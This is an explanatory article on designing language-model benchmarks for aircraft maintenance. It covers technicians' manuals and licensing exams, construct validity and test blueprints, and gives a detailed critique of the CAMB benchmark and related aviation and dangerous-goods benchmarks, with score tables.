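# Building language-model benchmarks for aircraft maintenance and other safety-critical engineering

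## Aircraft maintenance work and how language models are tested

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by training on very large collections of text. Developers and buyers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with reference answers, a scoring rule and a procedure for running models on them. The best-known benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and academic subjects. Researchers have also begun to build them for regulated engineering trades, in which a wrong answer can contribute to an accident. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, assembled from textbooks, manuals, repair cases and examination questions. To judge whether such a test measures anything useful, readers need to know something about what maintenance staff do, which documents they work from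 and how regulators examine them.

### From a crew report to a signed release

As an invented but typical example, suppose the crew of an airliner see a caution light for a pitot probe heater during descent. The probe is a forward-facing tube that senses the pressure of the oncoming air, which the aircraft uses to compute its airspeed. The heater keeps ice from blocking the tube. After landing, the crew write the fault in the aircraft's technical log, and a technician starts work on it at the gate.

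The technician first matches the crew's sentence to an entry in a manual, which Boeing calls the fault isolation manual (FIM) and Airbus calls the troubleshooting manual (TSM). Both follow the ATA chapters, a standard numbering of aircraft systems named after the Air Transport Association, an American airline body. Chapter 30 covers ice and rain protection, chapter 32 covers landing gear, and chapter 34 covers navigation. The technician uses the crew's observation, or a code from the aircraft's maintenance computer, to find a numbered task. The task lists the possible causes (the heating element, the circuit breaker, the wiring, the unit that monitors the current) and the checks that distinguish them. The technician confirms that the breaker is closed, looks for voltage at the connector and measures the resistance of the element, using each result to determine the next step.

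Suppose the element has failed. The fault isolation task refers the technician to the aircraft maintenance manual (AMM), which contains the procedures for removing, installing, servicing and testing parts. Probe heating is in chapter 30, but the probe itself is normally in chapter 34 because it is a source of air data. The AMM task gives the safety precautions, the torque values, the leak check for the pressure line and the test required after installation. A separate parts catalogue gives the part number for this particular aircraft. The technician changes the probe, runs the tests and records the work.

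The aircraft still may not leave until someone signs a certificate of release to service. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014), the main EU text on keeping aircraft fit to fly, allows only "certifying staff" to sign it. These are the people responsible for releasing an aircraft or component after maintenance. A licence holder who signs without verifying that the work took place can have their licence suspended, limited or revoked.

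The law requires technicians to work from the manual, even if they remember the whole probe change, including the tightening values. Under the EU regulation, an approved workshop for light aircraft must "hold and use applicable current maintenance data", and Part-145, the annex for organisations that maintain airliners, imposes the same duty. Manufacturers revise their manuals, authorities order changes after accidents, and two aircraft of the same type can carry different parts, so a value that was correct last year, or on the neighbouring aircraft, may be wrong now. If a customer supplies the data, the light-aircraft workshop may hold and use them only while the job is in progress, which also makes it less likely to keep an outdated copy. A technician therefore may not rely on a tightening value that a language model recalls from its training, even if the value is correct.

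### How mechanics qualify

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies mechanics through a process described in its *Companion Guide to the Aviation Mechanic General, Airframe, and Powerplant Airman Certification* (2023). An applicant first needs a diploma from an approved school or documented practical experience. Applicants who want to work on both airframes and engines then take three written tests: General, with 60 questions, and Airframe and Powerplant, with 100 each. They have two hours for each test and need 70% to pass. All the questions are multiple-choice with a single correct response, and none depends on the answer to another. The FAA also publishes a blueprint, a table that sets each subject's share of the test. For example, electricity and electronics make up 5–15% of the General test, and human factors 5–10%. The agency acknowledges that such tests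 "can only sample the vast amount of knowledge" a mechanic needs.

Candidates normally take the oral and practical tests after passing the written ones. Since August 2023, all three kinds of test have been based on one document, the Airman Certification Standards, which divides the trade into elements of knowledge, risk management and skill and gives each element a code. For example, AM.I.A.K1 stands for electron theory, the first knowledge element under basic electricity in the General section. A candidate's written result lists the code for each missed question, and the examiner covers those subjects again in the oral test.

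The FAA bars candidates from consulting any reference material during the oral test but allows manuals during the practical test, in which the examiner watches them carry out real projects. Candidates must show that they can find and apply the right manuals. The FAA's earlier *Aviation Mechanic General, Airframe, and Powerplant Practical Test Standards* (2021), in force until July 2023, listed failure to follow approved procedures and exceeding the tolerances in the maintenance instructions as typical grounds for failing a candidate.

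Most applicants pass the written exams. Siao and McDonald (2026), in *The Impact of the PART 147 Act on FAA Mechanic Written Exam*, compared results from before and after September 2022, when new rules freed maintenance schools from fixed teaching hours and tied their courses to the certification standards. The pass rate was 81.6% among 17,310 applicants before the change and 85.4% among 30,513 after it, but they did not find the difference statistically significant. The higher rate also may not reflect better applicants, because the FAA's older reports counted only first attempts, whereas the report covering most of the later period counts a failed test as a pass if the student passes a retest within 60 days of graduation.

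European Union rules put more weight on written exams. Part-66, the licensing annex of Regulation 1321/2014, divides basic knowledge into 17 modules, from mathematics to propellers, and each licence category requires its own selection. A B1.1 licence, for mechanical work on turbine-engined aeroplanes, requires 13 modules, and a B2 licence, for avionics (the aircraft's electronics), requires 12. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/989* (2023) updated the syllabus and the examination rules with effect from June 2024. *ED Decision 2026/002/R* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, amended the Part-66 guidance to support a 2025 regulation on electric and hybrid aircraft. Any question bank drawn from this syllabus will need updating as the rules change.

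Within each module the regulation sets the depth of knowledge on a scale of three levels:

- Level 1 means familiarity with the basic elements, enough for a simple description in common words.
- Level 2 adds theory, formulae and schematics, and the ability to apply the knowledge using detailed procedures.
- Level 3 requires a detailed grasp of the subject and its links with others. The applicant must be able to work from the manufacturer's instructions, interpret results from several sources and take corrective action.

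The failed probe heater involves both anti-icing and navigation systems. A B1.1 applicant needs level 3 in anti-icing but only level 1 in navigation, while a B2 applicant needs level 2 in anti-icing and level 3 in navigation.

The examinations are uniform. Each multiple-choice question offers three answers, one of them correct, and the wrong ones must look plausible. The British CAA's *Appendix II — Basic Examination Standard (except for category L licence)* keeps this rule in the UK version of the standard. According to the examination-preparation guide *What Is EASA Part-66?*, the pass mark is 75% in every module, with no deduction for wrong answers. Candidates get 75 seconds per question, and a B1.1 applicant faces 592 multiple-choice questions in the first eleven modules alone. The only essays are two in Module 7, on maintenance practices. Someone who fails a module must wait 90 days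 before trying again, or 30 after tailored retraining at an approved school, and may make no more than three attempts in twelve months.

Much of the regulation concerns leaks. Candidates in the basic examinations may have only the examination papers in front of them. The authority must keep its questions secure and introduce new essay questions at least every six months, and schools may not reuse questions from their multimedia courses in an examination. Builders of language-model tests call the same problem contamination, which means that a model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers.

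After passing every module, a B1.1 applicant still needs five years of practical experience on operating aircraft, or two after an approved basic course, to get a licence. They must then add a rating for the specific aircraft type before signing off maintenance on an airliner. China's aviation authority issues its own licence and sets its own written exams, and Zhang and colleagues took some of CAMB's multiple-choice questions from licensing exams of this kind.

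### The parts of a benchmark

Of the requirements that regulators set for mechanics, the multiple-choice exam is the easiest to give to a language model. The following question illustrates how a benchmark works. A probe heater draws no current, although its circuit breaker is closed and the supply voltage is present at its connector. Is the most likely fault (a) an open circuit in the heating element, (b) a short circuit in the heating element, or (c) a blocked pressure tube? This question would suit Module 3 of the European syllabus, for which EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Continuing Airworthiness* (2024) lists calculations of resistance, voltage and current.

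The question, with its three options, is an item. The answer key lists the correct answers. Here the answer is (a), because a broken element passes no current, whereas a short circuit would normally trip the breaker and a blocked tube would upset the airspeed reading without affecting the heater's current. A metric turns the responses into a number. For multiple-choice items it is usually accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right. Blind guessing among three options would score about 33%, so a score of 40% indicates very little knowledge.

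The protocol is everything else about the run: the wording of the instruction, the documents available to the model, the maximum answer length, and how the scoring program extracts the chosen letter. These details can change a score, so two teams that test the same model on the same items with different protocols may report different results even if neither has made a mistake.

The protocol's choice between closed-book and open-book testing corresponds to the FAA's division between oral and practical tests. A model tested closed-book answers only from what it learned in training, while one tested open-book can also use documents or a search tool. The common open-book method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches relevant passages from a collection, such as a set of manuals, and gives them to the model before it answers.

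To find those passages, the program usually relies on an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that related texts have similar vectors. A good embedding model would place "pitot heat inoperative" close to "probe heater failure", though the phrases share almost no words. If it picks the wrong passage, the language model may reason correctly but from the wrong procedure. Zhang and colleagues, who regard RAG as the dominant approach in practice, therefore test embedding models as well as language models.

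A protocol also specifies whether the model works in thinking mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. With thinking off, it answers directly. The reasoning might be a few lines about current and resistance for the heater question, but it could run to many pages for a long troubleshooting case and take correspondingly more time and money.

### The case for a separate test

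The case for building a maintenance benchmark is that existing benchmarks largely leave maintenance untested. Zhang and colleagues write that evaluation of language models "primarily focuses on mathematical and coding reasoning tasks", and the earlier aviation benchmarks they cite cover safety and the understanding of aviation language. Tests of broad knowledge include engineering questions, but these are mostly academic and very different from picking the right fault isolation task for a particular aircraft. The argument has some merit because manufacturers restrict access to their manuals, so models may have been trained on little of that text. The trade's abbreviations and chapter numbers are also hard to work out from first principles.

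The opposite expectation is also reasonable. The heater question needs only elementary circuit theory, so a model that is good at physics should answer it without having seen an aircraft manual. Perhaps much of the licence syllabus is like that. The supposed gap therefore needs testing. If it is real, models with similar scores on general tests should score differently on maintenance items, or models that excel at mathematics and coding should fail on those items because they lack trade knowledge. If maintenance scores rise and fall with general scores, a separate benchmark adds little to what buyers and regulators already know.

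## Deciding what the benchmark measures and drawing questions from a syllabus

Whether maintenance scores follow general scores depends partly on which maintenance questions the builder picks. Circuit problems would probably rank models much as a physics test does, while questions about where components sit on one aircraft type might rank them quite differently. The builder therefore needs to decide what the benchmark should measure before collecting questions. In testing theory, the construct is the ability a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the scores support claims about that ability. The idea comes from psychology, where it applies to traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly.

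*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how the builders of language-model benchmarks handle this problem. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested or unclear. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review did not cover specialist engineering venues, so its figures describe general practice rather than maintenance testing.

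### Four abilities in maintenance

Someone who says that a model "knows aircraft maintenance" may mean any of four abilities. The failed pitot probe heater illustrates each of them:

- Recall of facts means stating from memory that probe heating belongs to chapter 30, or where the heater's circuit breaker sits on a given aircraft.
- Understanding of systems means predicting what a component will do from how it works, for example that a heater with a broken element will draw no current even with voltage at its connector.
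- Diagnosis means choosing the next check while several causes remain possible, and changing course when a result rules one out.
- Fitness to assist in real work means helping a particular technician with a particular aircraft. The model has to find the current manual task, notice when the crew's report leaves out something important, and admit when the evidence does not settle the question.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might know the location of every relay on an A320 and still recommend replacing three good parts when the fault is a chafed wire. Another model might diagnose faults well without knowing where the relays are, which hardly matters if the technician has to look up the location anyway.

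A model can answer an item correctly without using the ability the item is meant to measure. It could answer the heater question by reasoning about the circuit, or because its training text often put "voltage present, no current" next to "open circuit". The builder can distinguish these explanations by changing one fact. If the breaker trips each time someone resets it, a short circuit becomes the better answer, and a model that relies on the familiar phrase will probably miss the change. Bean and colleagues recommend including such variations, which human examinations rarely need. They also recommend scoring the components of a broad ability separately.

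A model can answer questions about regulations well but be poor at identifying where the answers come from. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) introduces DGEval, a benchmark on the international rules for carrying dangerous goods by sea. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 95.8% on multiple-choice questions about the rules but 36.8% when asked to name the section of the Code that contained the answer. Aircraft technicians also have to work from a document they can cite, so a maintenance benchmark that tested only the answers would miss this weakness.

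### From a syllabus score to help on the job

Suppose a vendor reports that a model scored 85% on syllabus questions and concludes that it can help a technician. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The questions represent the syllabus.
2. The model answered them by using knowledge of the subject.
3. The syllabus covers the knowledge that the job requires.
4. A model with that knowledge can apply it to a real task.
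5. A technician who uses the model does better work than one who does not.

Builders can choose questions that represent the syllabus, but many do not try. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Questions taken from old examination papers carry over the constraints of the original exam. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they do not test how a model handles awkward ones. Maintenance exams have a similar bias because candidates have 75 seconds per question, which is too little time to trace a fault through several pages of wiring diagrams.

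The model may also answer correctly without the knowledge being tested, either because the questions were in its training data or because badly written wrong options are easy to eliminate. Builders can reduce the first risk by keeping some questions private and the second by asking some without answer options.

The basic syllabus does not cover everything the job requires. It leaves out most of what is particular to each airliner type, so regulators require a separate rating for each one. Because it was written for people, the syllabus also omits whatever every candidate can already do. No licence paper checks whether an applicant will invent a part number instead of saying "I don't know", or will forget an instruction given ten minutes earlier. Examiners can assume that people who have come through a training school will not do these things, but they cannot assume the same of a language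 model.

The evidence is most discouraging on whether models can apply what they know. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft on 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting an engine or dealing with an electrical fire. The models read instruments and operated switches through software tools. A run counted as a success only if the model met every goal of the handbook procedure without breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks.

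Lack of knowledge does not explain all of these failures. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical outcome but left other required items undone. When a model omitted a step, Yuan and colleagues checked whether it had carried out that step in another attempt at the same task. Ten of the twelve models had done so in more than half of the cases. In those cases, the model would probably have answered a question about the step correctly.

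The models sometimes made mistakes by relying on sound general knowledge. The Cessna handbook tells pilots to open the cabin vents after an electrical fire only when they are sure the fire is out. Yuan and colleagues studied the written reasoning of four models in detail, and all four opened the vents too early in at least one run, to clear the smoke. Better models had less of an advantage on 20 tasks from scenarios where several models shared plausible but wrong reasons of this kind. A ten-point rise in overall success went with a rise of about 4 points on these tasks and about 12 points on the rest. The experiment concerns flying, and the models worked from memory, whereas a technician would have the manual open. Supplying the handbook might remove many of the errors. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a model with a high score on general principles will get the procedure for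 a particular aircraft right.

Establishing that technicians work better with a model requires a trial that compares technicians who have it with technicians who do not. Testing the model alone is not enough, because the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong, whether the technician notices, and how long the checking takes. Thomas and colleagues similarly advise against treating a high score on their own benchmark as a measure of "operational decision quality", because real shipping queries are often ambiguous or depend on facts that the Code does not contain, such as how someone packed a container.

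Regulators cover these gaps in human licensing with practical tests and years of experience on working aircraft, and they use the written paper mainly to screen out people who lack the theory. An apprentice who scores 85% has usually also learned to use tools and follow a task card on the same course. The model has had neither a practical test nor supervised work, so its 85% supports a much weaker conclusion than the same mark from a person.

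### Turning a syllabus into a blueprint

A builder can make the questions represent the syllabus by drawing up a blueprint, as the FAA does for its written tests. The builder lists the subjects, chooses a measure of their importance, and then divides the items among them in proportion. In a 300-item test, subject *i* receives 300 × *w*ᵢ / *W* items, where *w*ᵢ is the subject's importance and *W* is the total importance of all subjects.

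Teaching hours are the easiest measure to obtain. The table below divides 300 items among the subjects of an invented 600-hour course, first by teaching hours and then by risk. Dividing by hours gives each subject one item for every two hours of teaching. Dividing by risk uses invented ratings from 1 to 10 for how much harm a mistake in the subject could do. The ratings add up to 50, so a subject gets six items for each point.

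| Subject | Teaching hours | Items by hours | Risk rating | Items by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physics | 90 | 45 | 2 | 12 |
| Electrical fundamentals | 120 | 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Aerodynamics | 30 | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| Materials and maintenance practices | 120 | 60 | 9 | 54 |
| Engines | 100 | 50 | 9 | 54 |
| Flight controls | 40 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Landing gear | 40 | 20 | 8 | 48 |
| Human factors and regulations | 60 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
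| Total | 600 | 300 | 50 | 300 |

Dividing items by risk instead of hours raises flight controls from 20 items to 60 and cuts mathematics and physics from 45 to 12. The three theoretical subjects at the top of the table together fall from 120 items to 54. This can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A answers 90% of the questions in those three subjects correctly and 60% of the others, while model B answers 65% and 75%. With items divided by hours, A scores 72% and B scores 71%. With items divided by risk, A scores 65% and B scores 73%.

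Each allocation suits a different claim. Dividing the questions by teaching hours estimates how much of the course a model has absorbed, which would interest a training school. However, a subject may take many hours because it is hard to teach rather than because mistakes in it are dangerous. Dividing by risk is more useful to an airline, but the ratings are matters of judgement and apply to whole subjects, so a landing-gear question has the same rating whether it concerns a torque value or the name of a part. A builder who knows how often technicians work on each system could also multiply severity by that frequency.

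The blueprint also needs to divide each subject's items by ability. The 60 flight-control items, for example, might consist of 15 on recall, 25 on understanding and 20 on diagnosis. Without such a rule, writers tend to fill the quota with recall questions, which take the least effort to write. A builder who wants to report subjects separately should also set a minimum number of items for each, because with only 12 aerodynamics items, a single answer moves the subject score by about 8 percentage points.

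DGEval provides real ratings for comparison. Two experts at NCB Hazcheck, the British dangerous-goods company behind the benchmark, rated 20 subject areas from 1 to 10 by how dangerous an error would be, and discussed their differences until they agreed. Their ratings run from 4, for general provisions, to 10, for subjects such as keeping incompatible goods apart within a container. In a 300-item test weighted by these ratings, each subject rated 10 would get about 20 items and general provisions would get about 8, compared with 15 per subject under an equal split. Because the experts used only the upper part of the scale, weighting by risk would change the test much less than in the invented example.

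Thomas and colleagues use these ratings to weight the subject scores in the average, rather than to decide how many questions to ask on each subject. Adding questions on a subject therefore makes its score more precise without giving it more influence. If a builder reports plain accuracy instead, each added question also increases the subject's share of the total score.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this choice mattered for their cockpit tasks. They scored the models twice, first counting every task equally and then every scenario equally. The two methods differ because some scenarios contained 12 tasks and others only two. Of 66 pairs of models, four changed order, and no model moved more than two places. In one large reversal, GLM-5.1 led GLM-5.2 by 7.3 points when tasks counted equally but trailed it by 1.4 when scenarios did, mainly because GLM-5.1 did far better on a single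 12-task scenario about engine failure in a twin-engined aircraft. The blueprint therefore matters most to a buyer choosing between two models of similar overall strength.

### CAMB's tasks and question bank

Feng Zhang, Chengjie Pang, Yuehan Zhang and Chenyu Luo designed CAMB to find gaps in models' maintenance knowledge and reasoning, so that developers could close them with further training or better retrieval. Embedding models and language models both attempt its seven tasks, in forms suited to each type of model. The last column of the table is a judgement about which ability each task mainly requires and does not come from Zhang and colleagues.

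| Task | Samples | Main ability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 7,969 | Recall, some understanding |
| Matching fault descriptions to manual entries | 5,984 | Reading manual language |
| Matching or translating Chinese and English terms | 1,336 | Bilingual vocabulary |
| Assigning text to ATA chapters | 613 | Recognising systems |
| Answering written questions | 202 | Recall and understanding |
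| Assigning a fault to an aircraft system | 100 | First step of diagnosis |
| Following a fault tree | 50 | Diagnosis |

Almost half of the 16,254 samples come from the multiple-choice bank, and 0.3% come from the 50 fault trees. Zhang and colleagues report the language models' results separately for each task, so an average does not hide the results on the small tasks. But in their summary they emphasize multiple-choice accuracy, which they give as between 60% and 70%.

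The bank has two parts. One contains 6,974 questions that the article describes as covering 12 aircraft types. The results list 12 sets of questions, but these cover only eight aircraft, because the 737 Classic, 737NG, 767 and A320 each have one set for mechanical systems and another for avionics. The other four sets cover the Dornier 328 regional airliner and three business jets. The second part contains 995 questions from open online sources in seven fields:

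- aircraft structures and systems
- airframe structure repair
- component repair
- maintenance and technical support
- avionics
- mechanics' professional skills
- licensing examinations

Zhang and colleagues publish scores for the 12 aircraft sets but not for these seven fields. So readers cannot compare the models' general licence knowledge with their knowledge of a particular aircraft type, or tell whether the openly available questions were easier.

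The mix of aircraft in the question bank affects the overall score. The strongest model in the multiple-choice test, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, answered 82.5% of the A320 mechanical questions correctly but only 54.4% of those on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. Its overall score of 68.9% would rise if the bank had more A320 questions. An airline with an all-Airbus fleet would learn more from the two A320 scores than from the overall score.

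Zhang and colleagues write that they worked from "the teaching syllabus and our understanding of the civil aviation maintenance field", together with industry data. They do not match questions to syllabus subjects or give the number of questions for each subject or aircraft. They also do not explain how they selected the questions or describe any expert review of the bank. They do report that people checked the paragraphs in the translation set and corrected every fault tree. Somebody may have checked the multiple-choice questions too, perhaps the examiners who first wrote them, but readers cannot confirm this from the article.

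These omissions make it hard to say what the bank measures. Zhang and colleagues describe CAMB as emphasising reasoning and engineering decisions, but the sample question they print asks where a DC power control component is installed and offers four locations, including the left and aft electronic equipment bays. A model cannot work out the answer from first principles, and a technician would look it up. One example cannot characterise nearly 8,000 questions, but Zhang and colleagues have released the benchmark, so the matter would be easy to settle. Two licensed engineers could label a random sample of a few hundred items by subject and ability and publish the table. The table would give CAMB a blueprint after the fact and show which subjects need more questions.

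### Questions from a training platform and from automatic generation

DGEval drew on a better-documented source, the questions experts had written for NCB Hazcheck's online courses, which train people who consign, pack, load and carry dangerous goods. Thomas and colleagues found 609 questions that matched the current version of the Code and removed 89 that depended on images, leaving 520 in 20 subject areas. Removing the image questions narrowed what the benchmark measures, because part of the job is recognising warning placards and checking by eye how workers have packed the goods. A text-only maintenance benchmark likewise can't test whether a model can read wiring diagrams or recognise worn parts.

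The benchmark has four parts and 1,678 items:

- 520 multiple-choice questions appear as they do on the training platform.
- 360 of the same questions appear without options, so the model must write its own answer.
- 485 items test the Dangerous Goods List, the Code's central table, for example by asking for the official shipping name that goes with a United Nations number.
- 313 items, also derived from the course questions, require the model to name the part of the Code that contains the answer.

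This design tests separately whether a model can recognise an answer, produce one, recall an entry in a table and identify where a rule is written. However, three of the four parts, with 1,193 items in total, come from the same 520 questions. The overall score gives each part equal weight, so any topic the course writers neglected will be missing from three-quarters of the score.

Subject labels show where models are weak. Averaged over all the model configurations, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 82–85% in the easiest subjects, which included classification and documentation. It was only about 50% on stowage (where on a ship the goods may travel) and on separating incompatible goods on board. A course with more questions on paperwork would have made every model look safer. Thomas and colleagues also linked subjects to jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its highest thinking setting,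 scored 82.3% on the material for packers and cargo handlers but 70.8% on the material for ship loaders. A maintenance benchmark could similarly report separate results for mechanical and avionics licences.

DGEval's blueprint for the Dangerous Goods List is less convincing. Thomas and colleagues drew the 485 items at random from 9,443 candidates, using expert weights for each column of the list. The experts rated subjects such as stowage and segregation 9 or 10 out of 10 as course topics, but rated the list's columns on the same subjects only 1 or 2. The segregation-group column, on which models did worst, has a weight of 1.3%, or about six questions. The low ratings may be justified, since a code in one column is only one step towards deciding where to put a container. But a model could fail every question on stowage and segregation in this part and lose only about nine percentage points.

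In *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a faster method, generating questions automatically and then putting them to several language models. Their team, mostly from the Chengdu Aircraft Industrial Group, was responding to the industry's interest in using models to design processes, choose materials and look up information about tools.

Automatic generation is cheap and easy to repeat when the source material changes, but the amount of text on each subject can end up determining the blueprint. Questions generated from textbooks, for example, will favour subjects with long textbooks, whatever their importance on the factory floor. A question written from a short passage also tends to be answerable from that passage alone, which favours recall over problems that combine several systems. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the benchmarks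 they reviewed used items written by language models, and they advise builders to verify such items with particular care. A sensible compromise for maintenance would be to fix the blueprint first, then have a model draft questions for each cell and licensed engineers approve every one.

### Aviation benchmarks with other constructs

Other aviation benchmarks have similar names but measure different things. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tests knowledge of airport and flight operations with 300 multiple-choice questions. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests numerical forecasting of aircraft motion and contains no examination questions for pilots. It uses 708 flight segments recorded on light aircraft. Each of the 41 language models tested received a series of past positions and instrument readings and had to predict the aircraft's next position and attitude, meaning its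 tilt and heading. A model could excel at this task without knowing about aircraft parts such as the pitot probe.

When one score combines several abilities, it can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, as PilotBench also shows. Wu and colleagues give 60% of the weight to numerical accuracy and 40% to what they call instruction adherence and safety compliance, which depends on whether the answer has all the required fields, valid values and the right format. QVQ-72B-Preview had an average error of 9.7, close to the best of any language model, but rarely followed the format and received 63.9 points. GLM-4-9B had an average error of 41.1 and received 69.0. A buyer who wanted accurate predictions would do better to compare errors than overall scores.

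ALUE, short for Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation, comes from the FAA and MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation. It is closer to maintenance because it tests how well models read technical text. According to the documentation for MITRE's *ALUE*, its tasks include answering multiple-choice questions from an aviation knowledge exam, finding the words in a passage that answer a question, summarising narratives and answering with the help of retrieved documents. Users can also add their own data, so an airline could test models on its own maintenance reports. A good result would show that a model can handle the industry's language, which it needs to find the right manual task, but not that it can complete a diagnosis. When MITRE (2025) announced the benchmark, it said the next step was to move from extracting information to applying it. In the planned tasks, a model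 would consult an aircraft's operating manual to find the correct flap and thrust settings for given conditions.

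## Turning manuals and repair records into tasks

Licence questions rarely require anyone to find the right manual task or follow a fault through several checks. To test these skills, a builder can use the documents that maintenance staff work with. Fault isolation manuals pair each symptom with a procedure, and repair records show how technicians dealt with real faults. Both seem to include the answers, so the builder does not have to write an answer key from scratch. Four of CAMB's seven tasks use technical text this way, but the answers are much more trustworthy in some tasks than in others.

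### Assigning faults and passages to systems

For the simplest of these tasks, Zhang and colleagues picked 100 faults by hand from FIM and TSM manuals and from repair cases. They labeled each fault with the aircraft system it was filed under in its source, for a total of 27 systems. The language model reads the fault description and a list of candidate systems and picks one. Random guessing would score about 4%, and the 13 models tested scored between 62% and 84%.

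In the sample prompt, cabin crew report a smell of kerosene during descent, and the candidate chapters include air conditioning and fuel. Either a fuel leak or contaminated air entering through the air-conditioning system could explain the smell, so the correct answer depends on where an author filed the fault. The same problem arises with the pitot probe and its heater, which belong to different chapters. A benchmark may reasonably test these conventions because technicians need to know them, but a model can choose the wrong chapter and still diagnose the fault correctly.

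A related task uses passages instead of faults. Zhang and colleagues cut the text of ATA chapters 21 to 30, which run from air conditioning to ice and rain protection, into 613 short passages and asked the models to name the chapter each came from. Scores ranged from 78% to 95%. The task is probably easy because a passage about hydraulic power will usually mention pumps or fluid. The task also omits landing gear, navigation and engines, which have higher chapter numbers.

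The wording of a fault description can matter more than the choice of model. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, studied 5,792 repairs of one family of cockpit displays at GE Aerospace. Each repair had a customer's complaint, a technician's report after diagnosis, and a note of the repair. They trained programs to predict, from one of these texts at a time, which assembly the workshop had replaced. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 across the three texts. Predictions from the technician's report scored 0.46 higher than those from the customer's complaint, a much larger gap than any between the modelling methods they compared.

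Ihshaish and colleagues conclude that a test should use only information available when someone has to make the decision. For an assistant at the gate, that means the crew's own description of the fault, before any diagnosis. CAMB takes many of its fault descriptions from manuals, which already describe the symptoms in standard terms, so its scores may overstate the models' ability.

### Matching faults to manual entries

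CAMB's matching task comes closer to the technician's first job, which is to find the manual entry that fits the reported fault. Zhang and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. They took true pairs from the FIM. Some pairs join a fault to its detailed description. Others, from chapter 49 on the auxiliary power unit, join a fault to the name of its entry.
2. They divided these pairs evenly among five embedding models. For each fault, the assigned model found the three other descriptions or entry names most similar to the correct one.
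3. They paired the fault with each of these near misses and labelled the new pairs false.

The result is 5,984 pairs, 1,496 true and 4,488 false. A language model receives one pair at a time and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

Wrong entries that closely resemble the correct one make the task realistic, because technicians have to tell such entries apart. If the fault were "captain's pitot heater inoperative", a randomly chosen wrong entry might concern a galley oven, which any model would reject. A wrong entry chosen by an embedding model would more likely concern the first officer's pitot heater or the heater for another sensor.

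However, an entry that closely resembles the right one may also fit the fault, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the false pairs. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on industrial equipment such as chillers and boilers, instead takes its wrong options from the monitoring rules that an embedding model rates least similar to the one in question. These options are less likely to be right by accident but may be easier to eliminate. When De Silva and colleagues raised the number of options from four to ten, the leading model's score fell by 13.8 points. For a maintenance manual, a builder could keep the similar entries as wrong answers and have a licensed engineer discard any that also fit the fault.

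The three-to-one ratio of false to true pairs affects how to read the scores, because a program that always answered "no match" would score 75% (4,488 of 5,984).

This comparison holds only if the language models saw the same mix of pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not state this outright, but the published scores indicate it. All 13 scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 5,984; for example, 82.07% is 4,911 pairs. Only about 60% of two-decimal percentages would match in this way, so 13 matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. A balanced test, with one false pair for each true one, would have 2,992 pairs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 2,992 gives 82.07%.

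The table orders the models by their matching scores. The models came out between September 2024 and July 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do, but weaknesses in the tasks would affect newer models too.

| Model | Fault to system (%) | Passage to chapter (%) | Fault to manual entry (%) | Fault trees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77 | 90.70 | 86.92 | 48 |
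| Claude Opus 4 | 71 | 92.01 | 82.07 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking on | 68 | 90.05 | 79.41 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking on | 68 | 86.95 | 78.21 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 91.19 | 77.29 | 26 |
| *Always "no match"* | – | – | *75.00* | – |
| QwQ-32B | 64 | 88.58 | 70.69 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking off | 69 | 87.44 | 69.20 | 44 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 74 | 94.94 | 62.90 | 58 |
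| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67 | 77.98 | 58.31 | 34 |
| Kimi-K2 | 84 | 92.66 | 55.56 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 78 | 92.82 | 49.28 | 50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 62 | 91.35 | 42.33 | 42 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking off | 63 | 78.30 | 41.64 | 34 |

Only five of the 13 models beat a baseline that always gives the same answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which scored highest on the multiple-choice test, scored 12 points below this baseline. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with about half as many errors as the baseline.

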